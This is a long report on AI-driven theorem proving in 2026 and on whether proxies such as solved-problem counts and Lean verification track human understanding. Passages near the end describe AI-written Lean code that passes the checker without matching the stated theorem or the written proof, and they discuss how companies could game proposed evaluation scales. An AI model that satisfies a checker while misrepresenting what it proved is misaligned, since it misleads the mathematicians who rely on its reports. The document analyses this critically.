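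Juhász mainly argues against the suggestion that mathematicians should keep AI away from certain problems. If those problems matter to the public, he says, excluding AI delays a benefit, and if they don't, it is unclear why anyone should pay people to work on them. This is a strong argument against a ban, but a weaker one against Thurston or Cohn, who want people to understand the results and can argue for that without a ban. The cancer analogy also depends on the fact that a drug can cure patients who have no idea how it works, and Cohn claims that most mathematics can't be used that way. Juhász assumes that the machine produces a readable proof that others can study and generalise, so he and Cohn may agree about much of what they want from it.

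Bessis says some of his former colleagues think the whole point of mathematics is to solve unsolved problems. For them, the number of problems solved is the goal itself rather than a proxy, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply to it. Bessis disagrees but concedes that his view is only an opinion.

### When "understanding" is an excuse

Juhász also says that the view that problems were just proxies started to circulate only after AI overtook people at solving some kinds of problem. Until recently, most mathematicians seemed to value problem solving highly, and many treated theory building as a means to it. Solving a famous old problem almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. Bessis, who holds that problems are proxies, admits that this view currently "looks like an excuse".

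The idea, which Thurston published in 1994, is older than the threat from modern AI, as are the dispute over the four-colour theorem and the habit of proving old theorems again. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls it a mistake to think that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems, and gives an example from the nineteenth century. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois developed a theory that explains which equations have such solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

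Juhász is still right that the profession rewarded solved problems. But it may have done so because it couldn't measure understanding, so his evidence fits Bessis's account as well as his own. Appeals to understanding become an excuse when the people making them won't say what would count as understanding, or change the standard whenever a machine meets it.

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, tried to measure more than whether a problem was solved. Ding compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding scored each text with statistical models trained to recognise features such as the explanation of a method, mostly from patterns of words and phrases. The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores.

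| Feature of the text | AI accounts compared with human papers |
|---|---|
| Emphasis on settling the problem | +1.01 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 |
| Generality | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 |

The results fit the complaint that machines settle problems without leaving much for others to build on. But the human papers addressed problems that AI systems later reportedly resolved or advanced, and authors who had made only partial progress would say more about limits and remaining questions. The scores also measure how a text presents its results, not what readers learn from it. A company could probably raise them by having its model add a few paragraphs on methods and open questions.

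Tao suggests a test that is harder to fake. Authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Authors could memorise an AI-written talk, but unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for. Learning enough to answer them would give the authors much of the understanding that the test is meant to detect, as proving a theorem once did. However, the talk shows only that the authors understand the proof, and each talk takes up experts' time, which is already scarce.

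### Proposals for new measures, and how to game them

Bessis proposes a Mathematical Intelligence Scale, or Mathematical Automation Scale, like the levels that describe self-driving cars. It would give credit for choosing problems, building concepts and simplifying theories as well as for proofs. An AI system could solve a whole set of research problems and still reach only level 3 out of 10. Bessis accepts that the levels would be subjective, but points out that choosing benchmark problems is subjective too.

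AI companies would have good reason to reach the next level with as little effort as possible, as schools did with pass marks. They could train models on the judges' past decisions or look for sympathetic judges. Mathematicians could also game the scale, since they would set the levels and benefit if machines ranked low. Bessis wants the top levels to be open-ended or seemingly out of reach. This may describe mathematics accurately, but mathematicians would find it harder to answer the charge that they were making excuses, unless they fixed the criteria in advance.

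In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Guo thinks nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from writing style, so evaluators would apply this rule to every paper. Authors would have much less reason to hide their use of AI, because a proof that AI could have found would get no credit either way.

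The result would depend heavily on how evaluators ran the comparison. An AI tool might well reproduce the proof that depends on Definition 9.3 if it were given the definition, but might fail without it. Evaluators would also need a tool that had not seen the paper or any work based on it. As the tools improved, the same paper would earn less credit each year, so authors would have an incentive to publish before the next model came out.

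Guo's scheme also rewards work for being hard to reproduce, and such work may not be valuable. An author could choose an obscure subject that gives AI tools little to learn from, or invent a concept that no machine would produce because it has no use. Guo would give modest extra credit for a clear account of failed attempts, but a language model could easily make one up.

Other proposals would move credit towards explanation. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* recommends giving more weight to choosing questions and to digesting and spreading the answers, and less to solving problems. Its authors would benefit, since choosing problems is part of their contribution. Tao wants less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on exposition, refereeing and building results into the standard theory. The multitask pay model supports such a shift if the rewarded work and the neglected work compete for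 the same hours. But Guo lists reorganising and expanding an explanation among the things AI tools do well, so work that Tao wants to reward more might get no credit under Guo's scheme.

Explanation can also become a poor target. Tao warns that AI may polish a proof until the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. In a paper written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao was very frustrated by Jean Bourgain's papers, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them. A committee that rewarded smooth exposition might have rated those papers lower.

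## Automated theorem proving in 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved many of the theorems that mathematicians most wanted. Nobody ran a trial to see how this affected understanding, so the evidence consists of individual cases of what a machine proved and how much people learned from the proof.

### The count of famous problems

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) includes a rough theorem count, made from Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems with help from Anthropic's Claude. From 2015 to 2025, mathematicians solved about three famous problems a year, none of them with AI. In 2026, 13 had been solved by the end of November, all with AI. Wikipedia listed ten of these, and Pagel added three that it did not yet include.

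The tally depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous. The 13 also include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is a physics proposal rather than a theorem. But these details are too small to explain the rise.

People working without AI solved none of the famous problems in 2026. If they still solved three a year on average, a year with none would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The tally is therefore weak evidence that machines replaced unaided human work on these problems rather than just adding to it, and understanding is most likely to fall if they did. However, mathematicians were using AI by then, and the tally counts a problem someone solved with a little AI help the same as one a machine solved alone.

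How much people learn from a result also depends on what they believed before. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry that mathematicians had expected to be true. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which most people had also believed. Such results correct a mistake even if nobody follows the proof. By contrast, almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so most of what people could hope to learn from its proof was why it is true.

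### First Proof

In February, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set AI systems a test called First Proof. They picked ten lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, put the total across all attempts at between six and eight. In the team's own tests, publicly available models had proved only two, and outside groups that linked several models together added one more.

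The authors had already proved all ten lemmas, so people mainly learned about the AI systems. One lesson was that their work is hard to check, and a score of eight out of ten doesn't measure the effort of finding the eight correct proofs. Litt said that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a mistake deep in a tedious calculation. OpenAI wasn't sure which of its own solutions were correct.

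The correct AI proofs also differed from the human ones. Litt could usually pick out the main ideas and obstacles in a human solution, but in an AI solution they were often completely unclear. Human authors often invented useful objects and terms as they went, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison from 2026, because people and models proved the same statements. Only the people's proofs reliably introduced new concepts. But the comparison covers ten lemmas and models from early in the year, and it relies largely on one reader's judgement.

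Bessis wrote in April that the ten questions were closer to technical lemmas than to serious research, and that several "oceans" separated them from work that deserves a Fields Medal. Within six months, AI systems had produced work at that level.

### The sphere-packing theorems

Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on how densely identical spheres can fit together in spaces of 8 and 24 dimensions. In early 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to translate the proofs into Lean, a process called *autoformalisation*. According to Bessis, nobody had done this before for theorems this important. The translation was about 200,000 lines long.

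The people who build Mathlib, Lean's shared library, were angry. They had spent years on a project to formalise the same theorems. In Bessis's account, Math Inc joined their effort, drew on what they had learned, went silent, and then announced that it had finished.

They also had a mathematical objection. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, uses the word *canonization* for turning a one-off formal proof into library mathematics that is general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the library. For example, a one-off proof might define a regular arrangement of points only in 8 dimensions. A library needs one definition that works in every dimension and fits the definitions of distance and volume that other proofs use. Kontorovich says this work is extremely difficult and often changes the definitions, and sometimes the theorem's statement. Math Inc's code had no such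 reusable parts, so adding it to Mathlib would not have helped anyone prove other theorems.

Experts already understood Viazovska's proofs, so the formal version gave them extra certainty but few new ideas. If the volunteers had finished it by hand, they would have had to add general definitions to the library. The machine produced the proof without adding them. Anyone could still have written them afterward, but Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first. In April Bessis called the code "orphaned" and said that the best models could do almost no canonization.

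Bessis clearly sympathises with the volunteers, and a single dispute is weak evidence about formalisation in general. But the mechanism is the same as in the multitask pay model. The task that outsiders could easily see received all the reward, so there was none left for the task that other mathematicians needed.

### Records for elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its *rank* is the number of independent families of solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, so they look for curves with higher ranks. The record was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024.

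In June 2026 David Renshaw of Carnegie Mellon University set up a public leaderboard for the search. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how people using AI found curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31 in August, and later three with ranks of at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others searched about 10¹⁹ curves. All the record curves came from a technique Noam Elkies invented in 2006.

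The record rose by three, but mathematicians are no closer to knowing whether ranks have a limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected somebody to reveal a new method for producing arbitrarily high ranks, but nobody did. Li did find several new surfaces that are good places to look for high-rank curves. For two decades, mathematicians had known of only one, Elkies's surface.

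### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes as saying that most of the results came from a single prompt.

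Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. All 372 would therefore cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failed attempts. That would barely pay a small group of researchers for a year.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to computational errors and counts 12 other papers that needed corrections, while Leech and colleagues count 14. These are small numbers out of 722, and human papers need corrections too. Readability was a bigger problem. *Primes between 8th powers?* calls most of the papers unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton says more mildly that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". Wilton cares about at least a dozen of the problems and expected checking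 and digesting the proofs to take months.

OpenAI also published very little about how its model found the proofs. Only ten of them came with the prompts and a summary of the attempts, according to Leech and colleagues. Mathematicians often learn from one another's failed approaches, and the model had failed on more than 3,600 problems.

Some people still learned something immediately. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used the trick for years without knowing that it applied so widely.

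### How people absorbed one October proof

The best-known October result is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros in the strip are symmetrical about the centre line, none of them has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

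This limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the limit is x^(7/8), or about 10⁷⁰ when x is 10⁸⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the limit to about 10⁴⁰.

The paper is 199 pages long, but number theorists had worked out its main ideas within two weeks. Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It connected old concepts and introduced no new ones, much as Bessis had predicted when he wrote about unnoticed links in the literature. It also used techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so the two were unusually well placed to read it. A proof built from unfamiliar parts would presumably have taken longer to understand.

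Other papers soon built on the result, in ways that required very different amounts of understanding. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) follows the original argument and keeps its formulas, but varies the parameters to get a better bound. This looks like real understanding of the argument, although OpenAI's Codex helped with the drafting and the search for better bounds. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also reworks the method, but lowers the boundary only slightly, from 0.875 to a value still above 0.87.

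By contrast, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the result as a black box. The constant measures how close the Riemann hypothesis comes to failing, and the hypothesis holds exactly when the constant is zero. Mathematicians had already shown that it is at most 0.2. The paper lowers this bound to about 0.14 by combining the October theorem with new arguments. It uses only one number from the theorem, 7/8, and states that nobody examined the theorem's proof for the paper. This counts against the view that a theorem is useful only to people who understand it.

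The theorems in all three papers soon lost much of their value. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November showed that the constant is exactly zero and made the better bounds on the zeta function's zeros unnecessary. What the authors and readers learned about the methods may well stay useful for longer than the results.

Mathematicians also began to rewrite the October papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's write-ups, which are sometimes hard to understand or lack citations. Terence Tao published a sketch of how to rule out *Siegel zeros*, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had troubled number theorists for decades. The quasi-Riemann proof also rules them out. The day after publishing his sketch, Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, asked readers to explore its argument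 through an older puzzle, the tenth discriminant problem, and to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

These projects show that mathematicians want to digest machine proofs and are willing to organise the work. But inviting people to rewrite a proof doesn't ensure that anyone finishes the rewrite, and most of the attention went to a few famous results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

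On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as Lean code, without a paper. The proof also covers the *generalised* hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Within a day, volunteers had checked it by computer and certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

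*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive, which contains 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no explanatory comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody could then explain the proof from beginning to end.

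Bessis had imagined something like this in April. In his "nuclear scenario", an AI company spends billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produces a two-million-line Lean proof. Mathematicians who complain that they can't read it look like sore losers. He didn't expect this exact scenario to happen. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Unlike most of the October results, this proof followed months of work in which an expert guided the AI. Even so, the expert did not fully understand the result.

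People already knew the outline. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and Stepanov's method is one way to prove it. The method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten points. Repeated zeros have no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Claude's decisive idea was to imitate them with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A specialist can learn something from that sentence, but it is far from a proof.

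The gap began to narrow within days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records what came next.

| Version of the proof | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 20 November | 17 million lines |
| Rubinstein's guide for human readers, unfinished | 22 November | 265 pages |
| Shortened Lean code, readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines |
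| Shortened Lean code, compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the shorter versions with Claude. The compact one is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and less than half the length of Math Inc's sphere-packing code. This suggests that Bessis's low opinion of machines' ability to tidy up proofs was already becoming outdated, though it doesn't amount to canonization. Alpöge had expected the argument to become far simpler.

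*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that a proof's size, relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, is a reasonable guide to how easy it is to understand. Length often comes from repetition. If the same 50-line argument appears 1,000 times, stating it once as a lemma and citing it 1,000 times reduces 50,000 lines to about 1,050. The lemma also gives readers a new concept to think with.

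The shortened Riemann proof only partly supports this. Sernau's team published a readable edition about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version evidently wasn't the easiest to read. If people began to reward short proofs, machines could cut the lines that help readers.

Rubinstein's guide gives a better idea of how much work remains. Rubinstein wrote it with three AI models and aimed for the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the top level of the argument but must trust Lean for the rest.

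People can use the theorem in the meantime. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption. For this purpose, the 17 million lines of code were as good as a readable proof. But Pagel points out that the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, and no one knows where they are.

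### Three proofs on one day

On 20 November, Alpöge and co-authors released two other results, one about the Euler equations, which describe fluid flow without friction, and one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Both show that the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time even if no outside force acts on it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three results by how well people had "digested" them.

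| Result | What people could read | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | A proof written for human readers | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes equations | A paper with a clear general strategy, still in need of proper writing | Yes |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Nothing | Yes |

A theorem count records these as three equal successes. All three had a Lean proof, heavy AI involvement and at least one author in common, but readers could learn much more from some than from others. Tao's ordering reflects this difference, which the count leaves out. It is a quick personal judgement made on the day, but anyone could rank the results again a year later to see whether the order has changed.

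On 3 September, Tao (2026) wrote that people value the Navier–Stokes problem mainly for the ideas it might inspire, since engineers can already model fluids well. He feared that a solution written mostly by AI would contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Five days later, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it.

The stronger proofs of 20 November suggest that the problem could still inspire work. They remove the outside force, and people can read the Euler proof. But Alpöge works for an AI company with its own unreleased models, so his success doesn't show that a graduate student could still get started in the subject, or would want to.

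### What a few months can reveal

On 20 November mathematics gained a correct proof of its most famous open problem, but no person could explain the proof in full. This one case shows that proving a theorem no longer guarantees that somebody understands why it is true, even when the proof has no errors and nobody is gaming the measure.

These cases are mostly the year's most famous results, which attract the best readers, so they can't show how often the proxy fails and probably overstate how quickly people absorb a typical machine proof. Two leading experts helped explain the quasi-Riemann proof because it used their own techniques. For most of the other October results, there is no comparable sign that anyone has absorbed the ideas.

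They also can't show how much people will eventually understand. Suppose mathematicians need two years to digest a difficult proof. A survey after two months would find very little understanding, even if they later understood the proof fully. Human proofs can also take years to absorb, but nobody has measured the usual delay, so there is no baseline for the machine proofs of 2026. Nobody tested what mathematicians understood before the year began either, which would have provided an audit measure.

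### Students, credit and unfinished work

Automated theorem proving affected some students well before anyone could judge what it would do to mathematics. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, a student asked to talk to Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, because "I really need some therapy". In late October another told her that, now models can do everything, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all". In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) thinks that her generation came to love mathematics through years of struggling with it, and worries that students who can look up every answer won't come to love it.

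Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, quotes an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and was now at a complete loss, and says he has received similar messages. He advises students to keep calm and carry on studying. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes how Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, angered students in a packed Berkeley classroom by warning them that their profession might not exist when they graduated.

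In *The Future of Mathematics*, by contrast, Avigad (2026) finds the tone of mathematicians' blogs "generally positive and encouraging". People with secure jobs have more reason to be cheerful, so both impressions may be accurate. Neither comes from a survey, and unhappy students are more likely than contented ones to write to a professor. Enrolment and dropout figures would be better evidence, but they will take years to collect.

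If students lose the habit of struggling with problems, they could also become less able to digest machine proofs, which somebody has to do. The readers who unpacked the quasi-Riemann result had spent years proving theorems of their own. The experiments with school pupils suggest that people who let AI do the practice may lack the skill later, but it is unknown whether the same holds for doctoral students.

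Some researchers are already advising others to avoid certain subjects. After the sphere-packing dispute, Patrick Massot, an expert in formal proof, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". He advised young people to choose less shiny projects that companies are less likely to destroy. Mathematicians once similarly advised students to avoid foliations, because Thurston was proving theorems about them too quickly.

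Competition also leaves mathematicians less time to explain their proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent several weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form before releasing an earlier result on the Euler equations in September. Tao (2026) says outside events forced them to publish far sooner than they planned. A proof written without AI was also published early. Alessandro Masullo had a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which another mathematician had been reading for months. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Masullo's draft a year ahead of schedule. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems with it within about eight hours.

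That speed is partly good, because a human referee might have needed months to find the same problems. But in both cases the race to be first took away time the authors had set aside to make their work clear.

Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, says that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect young people's ideas and recognise their contributions. Alonso (2026), in *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»*, explains that Buckmaster wants researchers to earn credit for clear exposition, collaboration and new methods instead of speed or publication in a prestigious journal. Under such a system, rewriting an October paper could help a student get a job, and Mathlib's volunteers would have a reason to finish what Math Inc started. But clarity, like the depth of a definition, is hard for a hiring committee to judge.

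## What a computer-checked proof certifies

Correctness is now easier to measure in mathematics than in any other field, though clear exposition is hard to judge. The proof assistant Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, regardless of the author's reputation or writing style. Formal checking is therefore a good case for testing how much even an excellent proxy can tell people about the goal it stands for.

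### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement describes what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that fits the description. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. An author who has such a function and a proof of A can combine them to prove B. Lean's kernel checks that the function accepts proofs of A and that the author has supplied one. It then determines that the result is a proof of B and compares B with the statement the author set out to prove. It checks every theorem the proof relies on in the same way, down to the axioms.

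As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, people have to trust the kernel but not the software that found the proof. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Users can also export the proof to a file and run a different checker on it.

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof also has to trust Lean's logic. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that this logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory plus an extra assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. Doubting Lean's logic is therefore much like doubting a modest extension of the set theory that mathematicians already use.

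### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before the release of the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his Xena blog. He lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if AI wrote the code.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
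| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A program that compares statements and lists the axioms used |
| Does the proof depend on a bug in the checker? | Several independent checkers |

Buzzard uses a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake when they couldn't prove the theorem, but they might not notice a mistake that made the theorem easier. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, for example, Lean would accept a proof based on a seventeenth-century argument.

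Some statements are too long to check at a glance. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem says, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A missing group would make the theorem false, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error, but the theorem would still be true if the list contained something extra.

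Compiling the code is simple in principle, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. His check was less independent than it sounds because it depended on the company's hardware.

To check that the code proves the right statement, a trusted person writes a short file containing only the statement. A program called comparator then checks that the submitted proof has the same statement, uses the same definitions throughout and adds no axioms. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. A person still has to read the short file to check that.

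A bug in a proof checker can make it accept an invalid proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted the refutation in July 2026 because of a bug, and so did an independent checker, nanoda, which should have caught the error. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

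Lean's developers responded with formally verified checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't fully independent. De Moura also warns that the software used to build con-leche could contain bugs, so Lean now includes a version written in another programming language. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

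### Lean code in the October release

Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard reported that about 290 of the results had Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

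Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The conjecture is about *multiplicity*, a number that measures how far a shape is from being smooth at a given point. It is 1 at an ordinary point on a curve and 2 where the curve crosses itself once. Algebraists define the same number for certain systems of numbers or functions, called local rings, and Lech conjectured that it can't fall when one such ring is extended to another in a well-behaved way. The paper covers the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but people still have to check the proof of the conjecture itself in the usual way.

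Anyone who treated the presence of Lean code as a sign that a computer had checked the main theorem would therefore be wrong about one time in eight. The error rate for the other results is unknown. Buzzard said nobody had systematically checked them against his questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

According to Buzzard, none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

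Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a much smaller audit that found the same weak point. A website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day, partly because a formal statement of the hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. According to the statement, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

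The exclusion of 1 shows why people have to read such statements. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Somebody had to check that the value isn't 0 to establish that the exclusion makes no logical difference.

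*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof checker Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

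Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run his checks. But Lean's official kernel and several checkers by other developers also accepted the proof, so confidence in the result doesn't depend on Claude.

The communities' certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis. For the generalised version, the release supplied its own formal statements, which had not had years of scrutiny. They are only a few lines long, but Artificial Wasteland shows that changing one "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" would make a statement false, because some of the functions have zeros on the edge of the strip. Sutherland's comparison confirmed that the code proves these statements as written.

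### When the written proof is a different proof

Alpöge published no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was nothing for the Lean code to contradict. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations has both a paper and a Lean proof, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two don't correspond.

They first show how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial gives 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but anyone who took it as a check of the original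 argument would have been misled.

Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper reverses a kind of differentiation and bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Both proofs break the function into waves and add up their contributions. Reversing the differentiation uses one derivative, and the paper uses three more to make the sum finite. The Lean proof uses four for the sum, so it assumes more about the function and proves a weaker lemma. A later bound on the fluid's pressure differs more seriously, because the Lean version involves an extra quantity and uses another method of proof.

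The Lean proof proves the theorem using the weaker lemma, so these differences don't cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong, either. But another mathematician might cite the stronger lemma from the paper, believing that a computer had checked it.

An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards staying close to the text, so the system can meet its target without translating the proof faithfully, as often happens with targets. If the written proof contains an error, Lean will accept the code only if it departs from the text.

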